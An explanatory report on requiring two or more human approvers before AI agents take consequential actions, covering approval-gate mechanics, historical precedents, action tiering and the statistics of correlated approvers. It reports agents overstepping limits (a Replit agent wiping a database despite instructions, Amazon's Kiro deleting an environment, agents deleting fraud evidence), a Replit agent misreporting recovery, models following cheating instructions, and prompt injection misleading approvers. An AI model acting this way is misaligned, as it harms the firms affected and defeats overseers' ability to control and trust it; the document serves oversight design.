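# Multi-party human approval for consequential actions by AI agents

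## What approval by several people is meant to prevent

Multi-party approval is a safeguard that requires two or more people to agree before an AI agent carries out certain actions. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act on computer systems as well as write text. For example, it can pay an invoice, restart a server or delete a file. Most of what an agent does needs no approval, and the safeguard is for the few actions whose consequences would be large or hard to undo.

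Approval by one person is already common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen of them ask a person to approve individual actions while the agent works, and none relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. But the approver is usually the user, who also gave the agent its task. Requiring a second person's approval changes what the safeguard can do, and gives some protection against one kind of danger that a single approver does nothing to prevent.

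### How an approval gate works

A language model by itself produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names a function and the values to run it with. For example, a tool call might name a function that cancels orders and give an order number. Software around the model reads the message and runs the function. An approval gate holds the proposed action before the function runs, until all the required approvers have said yes.

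OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building toolkit, describes how a person can approve or reject an agent's tool calls. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under a condition written in code. When the model calls that tool, the software checks for a recorded decision. If it finds none, it records the request as pending and pauses the agent's run without executing the call. Once a person approves or rejects the request, the run resumes where it stopped. The software then executes the call if it was approved, or sends the model a message that it was rejected. The pause can be long because the software can save the whole state of the run and load it later.

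People also fail to answer, so *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, specifies what happens when a request times out. A request continues only if it is approved. Rejection ends it, and a timeout either ends it or keeps it on hold, depending on the setting.

In OpenAI's sample program, one person approves or rejects a call by typing "y" or "n". A firm that wants two approvers has to add its own code to collect the votes, check that they come from different authorised people, and release the call only when there are enough. The general form is M-of-N approval, in which an action runs once M people out of a pool of N have approved it. The program that executes the call should also be separate from the agent and hold the passwords the agent lacks, because an agent that could log in to the bank on its own could act without approval.

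In an invented example, a firm that sells laboratory equipment and employs about 300 people runs an operations agent. The agent can pay suppliers, change production systems (the live servers that handle customers' orders) and edit access rights, which determine who may log in to what. A purchasing manager tells the agent to settle an overdue invoice. The manager is the requester, the person whose instruction leads the agent to propose an action. The agent finds the invoice and writes a tool call to pay €84,000 into a particular account, and the gate holds the call. The head of accounts and a budget holder from another department each receive an approval card, a message describing the decision they have to make. This card shows the amount, the payee, the account number and the agent's stated reason. If both approve, a payment program that the agent cannot alter sends the money. If either refuses,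 the program discards the call.

### Missile crews and bank clerks

The best-known precedent is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which requires two authorised people for an action so that neither can do it alone. At a Minuteman missile site, two officers receive a coded launch order and both check the code against a sealed copy, kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. Each also has a launch key, and they must turn the keys together. In the Minuteman II system, the keys were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The missiles still would not launch until another "vote" arrived from a different launch centre or an airborne command post, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*.

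In addition to physical separation, the rule requires each member of the pair to know the safety requirements of the task, be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, and step in to stop it, so simply being in the room is not enough (US Air Force, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs*, 2013).

The launch system also guards against wrongful refusals. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article on the later Minuteman III, Wiese explains that requiring votes from two crews stops one crew from "going rogue", while several crews together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. A milder version of this problem arises with AI agents, where an absent or stubborn approver can delay an urgent security fix.

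Launch officers verify that an order is authentic, but they do not judge whether it is wise. Major Harold Hering lost his Air Force career after asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Approvers at the laboratory supplier have a broader job than launch officers. They can usually be confident that the purchasing manager made the request, but they still have to decide whether the firm should pay.

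Under the maker-checker rule in banks, one employee enters a transaction and a different one confirms it. This is a form of separation of duties, which means that whoever proposes or carries out an action does not approve it. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a draft from the international body of bank supervisors, reported that supervisors reviewing major losses typically found poor separation of duties among the main causes. Someone who runs both the trading desk and the office that records its trades can take money or hide losses. The committee also lists approving a payment and paying it out as duties that cause problems when one person holds both. The Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* says such controls are aimed at honest mistakes and internal fraud, and requires the second person to be independent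 and competent.

When an AI agent appears to be the maker in a maker-checker scheme, approval by one human may not be enough, because the agent acts on somebody's instruction. If the purchasing manager asks the agent to make a payment and then approves it, the same person has acted as both maker and checker.

### An honest mistake

The simplest failure is that the agent misjudges a task and nobody stops it. An outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 may be an example, though Amazon disputes the cause. According to GeekWire, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured access role. It said that the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that the event affected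 one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions.

The Decoder, citing the same *Financial Times* report, says the engineers did not need the second person's approval that would normally have been required, because Amazon treated the AI tools as extensions of the people operating them. Amazon's list of remedies includes mandatory peer review for production access. A second engineer looking at the proposed deletion would have had a chance to object, whether the fault lay with the model or with the permissions.

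Approvers make mistakes too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested designs for controlling agents that go beyond their task. In one condition, participants wrote standing rules about what to allow, what to forbid and what the agent must ask about. Agents in that condition carried out 148 overreaching actions, and users had personally approved 133 of them. These figures don't show how often users approved overreaching requests, because they leave out every action that users or their rules blocked. Some of the approvals may have been careless. Over longer use, people could also make more mistakes through approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with many mostly harmless requests.

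A second approver provides another chance to catch a mistake. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice for €8,400 as €84,000 and the head of accounts, in a hurry, approves the payment. A budget holder who opens the invoice itself will probably notice the extra digit. A single approver with more time might also have caught it, so the second approver adds to the protection against mistakes that one approver already gives.

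### An agent that misleads its approver

An agent may give a convincing explanation for a request that should not be approved. This can happen when an outsider has taken control of the agent, for instance through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. It can also happen when training has left the model with aims that nobody at the firm chose. In both cases, the agent has a reason to describe its action as harmless.

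Taking control of an agent can require very little skill. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested how agents responded to requests from people who did not own them, including people the owner had never mentioned. The agents largely complied as long as a request did not look harmful, even when it had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner. At the laboratory supplier, an email that appears to come from a supplier and gives "updated bank details" might be enough. The agent would propose a payment to the new account and put "overdue invoice" on the card, and an approver who read only the card would think the payment was routine.

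With two approvers, the agent has to deceive two people. This is harder if one of them phones the supplier or compares the account number with the signed contract, but hardly any harder if both read the same summary, because one false sentence can deceive them both. Replacing the second person with a second AI model has a related weakness, since text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate the model checking it. Wang and colleagues call this a circular dependency. A second approver therefore helps here mostly by adding a second source of evidence, and one diligent approver who checked the contract could provide much of that benefit alone.

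### One person with a willing agent

Sometimes an agent does exactly what it was told, but the instruction itself is harmful. Before AI agents, a manager who wanted to pay a friend's sham company usually needed a clerk to enter the payment, and the clerk might refuse or tell someone. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do that work instead. Anthropic wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" such attempts have needed, and to refuse. Inside a firm, the clerk provides the same check on a smaller scale, and an obedient agent can remove it.

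Experiments suggest that software refuses dishonest instructions less often than people do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants write instructions for an assistant, either a person or a language model. In one task the assistant reported die rolls, with more money for higher numbers. In the other it declared earned income, 35 per cent of which was due to the Red Cross as a tax. Human assistants carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. The sums were small and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a current agent would behave. Explicit prohibitions reduced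 the models' compliance, but the most effective one named the specific form of cheating, which is possible only if somebody has foreseen it.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. In a scenario from *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive orders an agent to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and of violence against an employee. Some agents refused, but others deleted the messages, sometimes after reasoning openly that they were protecting the company from criminal liability.

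Köbis and colleagues also found that requesters can profit from a machine's cheating without explicitly asking for it. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95 per cent were honest. When they instead set a machine's goal on a dial from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, only about 15 per cent chose honesty. An approval gate works against such vague requests because somebody has to approve the particular payment or deletion by name.

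Someone other than the requester must approve the action. If a purchasing manager's own approval is enough to release a payment, the approval gate offers no protection against the manager. A clearer approval card would not help, since the manager already knows what the payment is for, and neither would more time or better training. A careful single approver can reduce mistakes and see through some deceptions, but cannot act as a check on themselves. A firm that bars requesters from approving their own requests has in effect adopted a two-person rule, with the requester as one of the two. A firm that requires two approvals but lets the requester give one of them has only one outside check.

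Requiring a second person's approval makes misuse harder, because the manager has to find an accomplice and must reveal the plan to someone who could report it. The two could still collude.

### Separate judgment and real knowledge

All of this assumes that the approvers judge separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards against AI fail, warns that the number of checks provides little assurance by itself, because checks that share a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together. If each of two approvers misses one bad request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one in a hundred. If the second approver follows the first, the figure stays at one in ten. For this reason, a check made from the original evidence, without knowing what the other checker found, is called independent, and one made after hearing or seeing the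 first checker's result is called primed. Approvers must also be free to say no, since a junior accountant who cannot refuse the finance director adds only a signature. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists this freedom among reviewers' basic needs.

Approvers also need to know what they are approving. Two people who judge separately will still tend to make the same mistake if the card they rely on is false or unreadable. Even an accurate card may not give them enough information. The sample program in OpenAI's guide shows the approver the name of the tool and the exact values the agent wants to pass to it, and asks for a yes or no. For the payment to the laboratory supplier, the approvers would see a function name, a sum and a bank account number. Even if all of these were correct, neither approver could tell from them whether the account belonged to the supplier.

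## Deciding which agent actions need more than one approver

An agent may take thousands of actions a day, so a firm cannot have two people approve each one. Someone has to decide in advance which actions run automatically, which need one approver or two, and which the agent may never take. Laws and standards settle this for very few actions, so the firm has to decide for most of them.

### What laws and guidance require

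Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two people in one narrow case, remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a caution from governance specialists, applicable to any such rule, that oversight depends on a person who knows enough to notice that something may be wrong.

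The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so some of the most likely users may be exempt. It also does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a door lock that compares an employee's face with their photograph on file. Under the Act's preamble, the person operating the system can count as one of the two.

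None of this applies yet. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. The amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets a new date of 2 December 2027 for the category that includes remote biometric identification and leaves Article 14 unchanged. A system already in use by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

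In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a broader provision, AC-3(2) "dual authorization", in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. It requires two authorised people to approve certain privileged commands or other actions, which each organisation specifies for itself. NIST presents the control as a protection against insiders and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of delay where public safety depends on an immediate response. AC-3(2) is in none of NIST's standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems, so it is optional unless a contract or another rule requires it. Candidates for the list of actions appear in related controls in the catalogue, and include changes to a system, deletion of audit records and destruction of backups.

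Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has guidance written specifically for AI agents. It asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits set by the user. The international consensus on AI safety that Singapore convened in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors, similarly calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Its principle on human oversight does not specify a number of approvers. The consensus also says that a firm can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible for routine work, but a long record of correct payments is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a forged invoice.

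On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework it wrote with banks and technology companies. MAS wrote it because agents act "at a speed beyond practical human intervention", as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) puts it. The framework covers what an agent is authorised to do, how a firm assesses each proposed action before it runs, and what records the firm keeps. MLex's *Singapore sets AI agent safeguards for banks, financial-services firms* (2026) lists payments and wealth management among the intended uses, with pilots to follow. But SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards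 for financial institutions* (2026), so it does not require banks to add a second approver.

### Four questions about each action

A firm should classify actions by the values the agent would fill in as well as by the tool it would use, because one tool can do both harmless and dangerous things. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents that manage server clusters, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program run. Most values are routine, but zero shuts the program down. At the laboratory supplier, "pay a supplier" is likewise several actions, depending on the sum and on whether the bank account is new.

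For each action, the firm asks:

1. How much could it lose if the action is wrong and nobody corrects it? The laboratory supplier calls a loss severe if it exceeds €20,000 or stops customers from ordering.
2. Could the firm undo the action by itself within a working day, using a method it has tested?
3. Does the action send money, information or a message outside the firm? If so, any correction may need an outsider's cooperation.
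4. Does it weaken one of the firm's own checks? These include the approval rules, the logs, and the records that approvers compare a request with.

The answers determine the action's tier. The agent may never add to its own powers, erase the record of what it did, or cast an approver's vote. Any other action that weakens a check needs two approvers, and so does a severe action that the firm could not undo by itself. A remaining action needs one approver if it is severe, if the firm could not undo it by itself, or if it has effects outside the firm. The agent may take all other actions without approval.

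| Action | If it is wrong | Can the firm undo it? | Reaches outside? | Weakens a check? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of four web servers | The site slows down | Yes | No | No | Automatic |
| Pay a €320 invoice to an account on file | €320 lost | No | Yes | No | One approver |
| Let a new accounts clerk read supplier invoices | The wrong person sees prices | No | No | No | One approver |
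| Update the live order system | Severe: orders stop | Yes, in ten minutes | No | No | One approver |
| Pay an €84,000 invoice | Severe | No | Yes | No | Two approvers |
| Replace a supplier's bank account on file | Severe: later payments go astray | Not once money has left | No | Yes | Two approvers |
| Delete and rebuild the live order database | Severe: orders lost | No, restoring takes two days | No | No | Two approvers |
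| Raise the sum at which a payment needs two approvers | Severe | Not once money has left | No | Yes | Two approvers |
| Give itself administrator rights | Severe | Uncertain | No | Yes | Forbidden |

The change of bank account is the easiest of these actions to put in the wrong tier, because it moves no money and can look like a routine update to contact details. The firm should treat it like the largest payment that could go to the new account. A careful approver will compare later payments with the account on file, so a false entry would defeat that check for every invoice that follows.

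The clerk's access is also only partly reversible. The firm can withdraw it in a minute, but the clerk will still have read the invoices. If the new access let the clerk approve payments, it would affect a check on payments, so granting it would need two approvers.

Other published schemes are broadly similar. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, allows agents to read data without approval and recommends one reviewer for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers. Allowing agents to read without approval is too permissive for some data. Once an agent has read the payroll, salaries are in the text it works from and can end up in a later email, so the firm should treat access to confidential records as a separate action when deciding what needs approval.

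AWS also recommends considering a request's circumstances, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. At the laboratory supplier, the fortieth €320 payment in one night should need stricter approval than the first. The €20,000 threshold applies to single payments, so the firm also needs limits on total spending over a period. Circumstances should only move a request into a stricter tier, because an attacker could wait for a quiet week if that made approval easier.

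### Whether an action can really be undone

A firm should test whether an action can be reversed rather than rely on the agent's report. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on controlling agents, recounts a July 2025 accident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform wiped a live database after the user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The agent then reported that it could not restore the lost records, which covered about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, but the restoration worked. Wrongly believing that the data could be restored would have been worse, because a firm that wrongly trusts its backups will let a deletion through with too little review.

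Where a second approver would be burdensome, the firm can sometimes make the action easier to undo instead. The agent could rename the old order database and keep it for a month, so that an engineer can switch back to it in minutes. The action then needs only one approver. The approval a command needs may also depend on the system it runs on. In Podala Narasimha's scheme, an agent can change a development system automatically, must notify someone when it changes a staging system (where engineers test changes before release), and needs approval in production.

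### A second approver or a ban

Published schemes differ on deletion. The UT Austin lecture requires either two people or a "break-glass" procedure for destructive actions, such as deleting data or replacing a master key. A break-glass procedure is an emergency route with stronger identity checks, fuller logging and a review afterwards. Podala Narasimha forbids agents to delete anything in production, even with approval, but lets them propose deletions for a person to review and apply. Neither source measures which approach prevents more damage.

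The choice between requiring two approvers and banning an action should depend on how often the firm needs the agent to do it. The laboratory supplier has to pay large invoices every week, so banning the agent from paying them would make it much less useful. The supplier may need to delete and rebuild its order database only once in three years, and an engineer can do that by hand. Banning the agent from doing it would cause little inconvenience, and nobody could persuade approvers to make an exception. So although the four questions put the deletion in the two-approver tier, the supplier would be better off forbidding it.

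In an emergency, waiting for approval may do more harm than acting, for example if an attacker is inside the network and both approvers are asleep. The firm should write an emergency procedure into its rules beforehand and name the people who may use it.

### Changes to the gate's own rules

Suppose one administrator could raise the two-approver threshold from €20,000 to €100,000. The €84,000 payment would then need only one approval. The administrator could bypass the second approver, and so could anyone who deceived the administrator. Requiring two approvals for a payment therefore protects the firm only if it also takes at least two approvals to change that rule, the list of approvers, or the software that counts their votes.

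Forbidding such changes altogether is impractical, because approvers leave and prices rise. At the laboratory supplier, a person proposes the change, two others approve it, and a program outside the agent's reach applies it. The agent may draft the wording but may not apply the change or edit its own permissions. Podala Narasimha builds the same restriction into the servers, which reject any agent's attempt to alter the area where the agents run. A separate team controls the agents' cloud permissions, so an agent cannot widen them by editing its own settings.

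Changes that only tighten the rules can be easier to make. One person should be able to suspend the agent at once, and Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action for this. Some changes, though, are less strict than they look. If the firm requires two approvals and enlarges the pool of approvers from three people to ten, a dishonest requester has 45 possible pairs to try instead of three.

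Clicking "always allow" also changes the rules, although it looks like an ordinary approval. If the budget holder can click it for payments to one supplier, one person can move those payments into the automatic tier. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command or resource, and never approving a whole type of operation without limits. It also advises excluding higher-risk operations from standing approvals or having people reconfirm those approvals regularly. The laboratory supplier should not allow standing approvals for anything in the two-approver tier.

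### What happened when people wrote the rules

Sorting actions into tiers assumes that people make better decisions in advance than under the pressure of a request. Ting Yan tested part of this assumption in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

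One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a language model had already reviewed the actions, let eight through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching actions. Before the day began, participants in the third group wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

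| | Approve every action | Automated review | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching requests that participants approved when asked | 40% (96 of 238) | 46% (142 of 308) | 67% (133 of 199) |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on rules and decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

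The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, outside the random assignment. The original random sample, which had only 16 rule-writers, gave a similar result.

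The rules did little because most of them left the decision until the agent made a request. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. In the private-information category, every action was overreach, so "never" would have stopped all of them without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants also became more lenient when the request arrived. They approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they had said beforehand they would never want and that their "ask" rules later referred back to them.

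Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach only because nobody had asked for it. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32, 40 and 61 per cent. Some participants may also have liked the idea of a lounge pass, and no real money was at stake. The comparison between groups also needs care, because the rule-writers saw only the requests that their own rules sent to them. The experiment does not show why they approved more of those requests.

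The results for automated review are at least as troubling for a firm choosing tiers. The model referred every overreaching action to a person, which is the most such a filter can do, but people approved nearly half of them. Putting an action in the one-approver tier therefore guarantees only that somebody will see a request. If the firm already knows that the agent should not read employees' private messages, it should forbid that now rather than leave the decision to whoever is on duty. However, the participants' "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required. Narrower categories would reduce this problem, because "payments to new accounts" is easier to decide about in advance than "spending money".

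Yan did not test two approvers. Every participant supervised an assistant that worked for them, so the study does not show whether a budget holder with no stake in the request would have refused more often.

### Software that applies the tiers

Once the firm has chosen its tiers, software has to assign each tool call to one. AWS recommends using fixed rules to make this decision, with a language model's classification as an optional input that the rules then check. A model can handle tools nobody has listed, but AWS advises against relying on one that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, since a planted instruction could mislead both.

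Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Alongside the experiment, Yan had a model sort 120 tools by their likely consequences, using only each tool's name, description and list of inputs. When Yan simulated rules that banned whole categories of action, the model's labels let through 14 per cent of the tools that the bans should have stopped. Sending the cases with low confidence scores to a person reduced this only to 11 per cent, because most of the errors had high confidence scores. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels from one run to the next.

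For the laboratory supplier's agent, fixed rules are practical because the important values are already in the tool call. A few lines of code can compare €84,000 with €20,000 and check whether the account number is on file. The code should block any action until someone has classified it.

Where the software makes the check also matters. Podala Narasimha repeats the most important rules on the server that carries out the change, in case an agent gets hold of a password and bypasses the program that normally handles its requests.

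### The missing approval at Amazon

In the December 2025 Kiro outage at Amazon's cloud division, the agent's changes appear not to have needed the second approval that people's changes normally did. The Financial Times first reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to its report, an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer, also followed a change that had needed no second approval. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

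Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called this a problem of access control, not AI autonomy. In its published reply, Amazon said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption and that the claim of a second event affecting its cloud division was "entirely false". It did not say there whether the change would normally have needed a second approval. But Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards, which fits the newspaper's account that this change went ahead without it.

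The evidence that the agent skipped a normal second approval comes from unnamed employees, and Amazon has neither confirmed nor specifically denied it. The two accounts are compatible, because an engineer whose permissions are too broad can pass them on to an agent, which can then do in minutes what a colleague would otherwise have reviewed. Kiro's default setting would not have supplied the missing check either, because it requests approval from the engineer using it, who would be approving their own request.

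The approval tier should depend on the action, regardless of who or what carries it out. If deleting a production system requires two people when an engineer types the command, it should also require two when the engineer's agent sends it.

In March 2026, after more outages, Amazon adopted a different kind of rule, requiring a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports. An internal briefing had described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected many systems. Such a rule is quick to introduce because nobody has to classify actions first. But it sorts changes by the author's rank and by whether AI helped, which are poor guides to the damage a change could do. It would require a senior engineer to review a junior engineer's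 AI-assisted spelling correction, but it wouldn't apply if a senior engineer had an agent delete a database.

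## How much a second approver adds

At the laboratory supplier, an €84,000 payment needs two approvals, and a single refusal stops it. A harmful payment therefore goes out only if both approvers miss the problem. The chance of that depends on how often each of them misses a problem and whether they tend to miss the same ones. If they do, the second approval may take a lot of staff time and add little protection.

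### The arithmetic for two approvers

Let q be the probability that one approver misses a harmful request. If the two approvers' mistakes are unrelated, both miss it with probability q × q, or q². In practice their mistakes will usually be related to some degree, and the correlation r measures how closely. It is 0 if one approver's misses are no guide to the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same requests. The probability that both miss is

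q² + r·q(1 − q)

This follows from the definition of correlation. If two events each have probability q, their correlation r is the amount by which the probability of both exceeds q², divided by q(1 − q). The second term is therefore the extra risk from mistakes the approvers share.

In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who judged every action approved 40 per cent of the overreaching requests, so 0.4 is a reasonable value of q to try. Two such approvers would both miss 16 per cent of harmful requests if their mistakes were unrelated. If r is 0.5, they would both miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28, or 28 per cent. Out of 100 harmful requests, the first approver would let 40 through. The second would stop 24 of those if the mistakes were unrelated, but only 12 if r is 0.5.

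Approvers can make related mistakes without speaking to each other. Suppose half of all harmful requests are obvious, and each approver misses one in ten of them, while the other half are subtle, and each approver misses seven in ten. Each approver still misses 40 per cent overall. Even if they judge every request separately, both will miss 1 per cent of the obvious requests and 49 per cent of the subtle ones. Both therefore miss 25 per cent of all harmful requests, which corresponds to an r of about 0.38. Keeping approvers apart prevents them from copying each other, but both are still likely to miss a request that would fool almost anybody.

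Adding a second approver may also make each person less careful, because people tend to put in less effort when others share the task, an effect called social loafing. Suppose it cuts each approver's detection rate by a quarter, from 60 per cent to 45 per cent, so that q rises from 0.4 to 0.55. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair misses about 30 per cent of harmful requests, which is still better than the 40 per cent missed by one person working alone. With r at 0.5, the pair misses about 43 per cent, which is worse than one approver. At this level of loafing, the pair does better than one approver only if r is below about 0.39.

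The formula assumes both approvers are equally likely to miss a problem. If one of them is the dishonest requester, the pair misses a harmful request as often as the other approver would alone.

### Larger pools of approvers

For M-of-N approval, suppose that all N people in the pool vote, and that each says yes with probability p, independently of the others. The request gets the M approvals it needs with probability

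Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = M to k = N

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of N. Each term is the probability of exactly k yes votes, and the sum covers every outcome with at least M. For a 2-of-3 rule, there are three ways to get exactly two yes votes and one way to get three, so the total is 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

A designer has to calculate the effect of a second approver separately for harmful requests, which the approvers should stop, and legitimate ones, which they should let through. The table below assumes that one reviewer has a 24.2 per cent chance of approving an unsafe request and an 85.8 per cent chance of approving a legitimate one. These rates come from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) and are for the best of four interfaces tested on people working alone.

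| Rule | Votes per request | Unsafe requests that pass | Legitimate requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1 | 24.2% | 85.8% |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 14.7% | 94.5% |
| 3-of-5 | 5 | 9.5% | 97.7% |
| 2-of-5 | 5 | 35.0% | 99.8% |

The 2-of-2 rule is the strictest in the table, and it also blocks the most legitimate work. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe. One approver would let through two or three of the unsafe requests and refuse about 141 legitimate ones. Two approvers who must both agree would let through fewer than one unsafe request on average, but would refuse about 261 legitimate ones, which someone then has to review again. If refused requests go unchanged to a new pair of approvers, an unsafe one has a 5.9 per cent chance of approval each time.

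A 3-of-5 rule does better than one approver on both counts, because one person's odd judgment in either direction rarely decides the outcome. But it takes 5,000 votes to process the 1,000 requests.

The 2-of-5 rule lets through 35 per cent of unsafe requests, more than a single reviewer would, because five people see each request and only two need to miss the problem. Enlarging the pool while leaving M at two therefore weakens the check, even when everybody is honest. This happens when a refusal leaves the request open for someone else to approve. Three people can then object to the €84,000 payment and it will still go out if the other two approve it. If the first refusal ends the request, a request passes only if the first two people to answer both approve it, so the rates are those of the 2-of-2 rule, however large the pool.

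All these figures are illustrative, because each participant in Hossain and colleagues' study decided alone, and the table assumes that approvers in a group would make unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes were correlated at r = 0.5, the 2-of-2 rule would pass about 15 per cent of unsafe requests instead of 5.9, and about 80 per cent of legitimate ones. The calculation also assumes that each of five approvers is as careful as one person working alone. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades, mostly in simulated control rooms and cockpits.

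### Two people watching the same machine

In an experiment by Domeinski and colleagues (2007), participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Some believed they were working alone, and others believed a crewmate was doing the same monitoring. Those who thought they had a partner checked the system less often, which put them at greater risk of missing its failures, according to *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016). The experiment does not show whether two people would do better than one, because it did not compare them directly and people working alone scored so close to the maximum that a pair had little room to improve on them.

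Cymek and colleagues made that comparison in a later experiment. Their 36 participants, almost all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and watched an automated system that diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", a participant had to open two of the raw readings behind it. The system made 144 diagnoses, and participants could skip any of them.

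People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner each checked about 85, a quarter fewer. Counting a diagnosis as checked if either partner checked it, the pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. They would have covered about 137 if both partners had kept up the solo rate and chosen what to check independently. The pairs were clearly ahead for the first eight minutes, but their advantage shrank as the session went on, because people working alone checked more and people with partners checked slightly less.

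The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest gain for the pairs. It also measured only effort, because the automated system never made a mistake that anyone could catch.

In two experiments, Cymek (2018), *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured how many failures people caught when they again worked alone or with a partner. Some of those with partners learned that only the team's result would count. They checked less than people working alone, and each found 25 per cent fewer failures, the same proportional loss as in the example above where q rises to 0.55. As pairs, they found no more failures than one person did. The others with partners expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They checked about as much as people working alone, and as pairs they found more failures than one person did.

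This is the most useful result in the literature for someone designing an approval gate, because the remedy is easy to apply. The participants received no feedback while they worked, so expecting it must have been enough. At the laboratory supplier, the equivalent would be to record each approver's decisions separately and tell approvers that someone will review a sample with them. A log that nobody reads would probably help less, since approvers soon learn that it goes unread.

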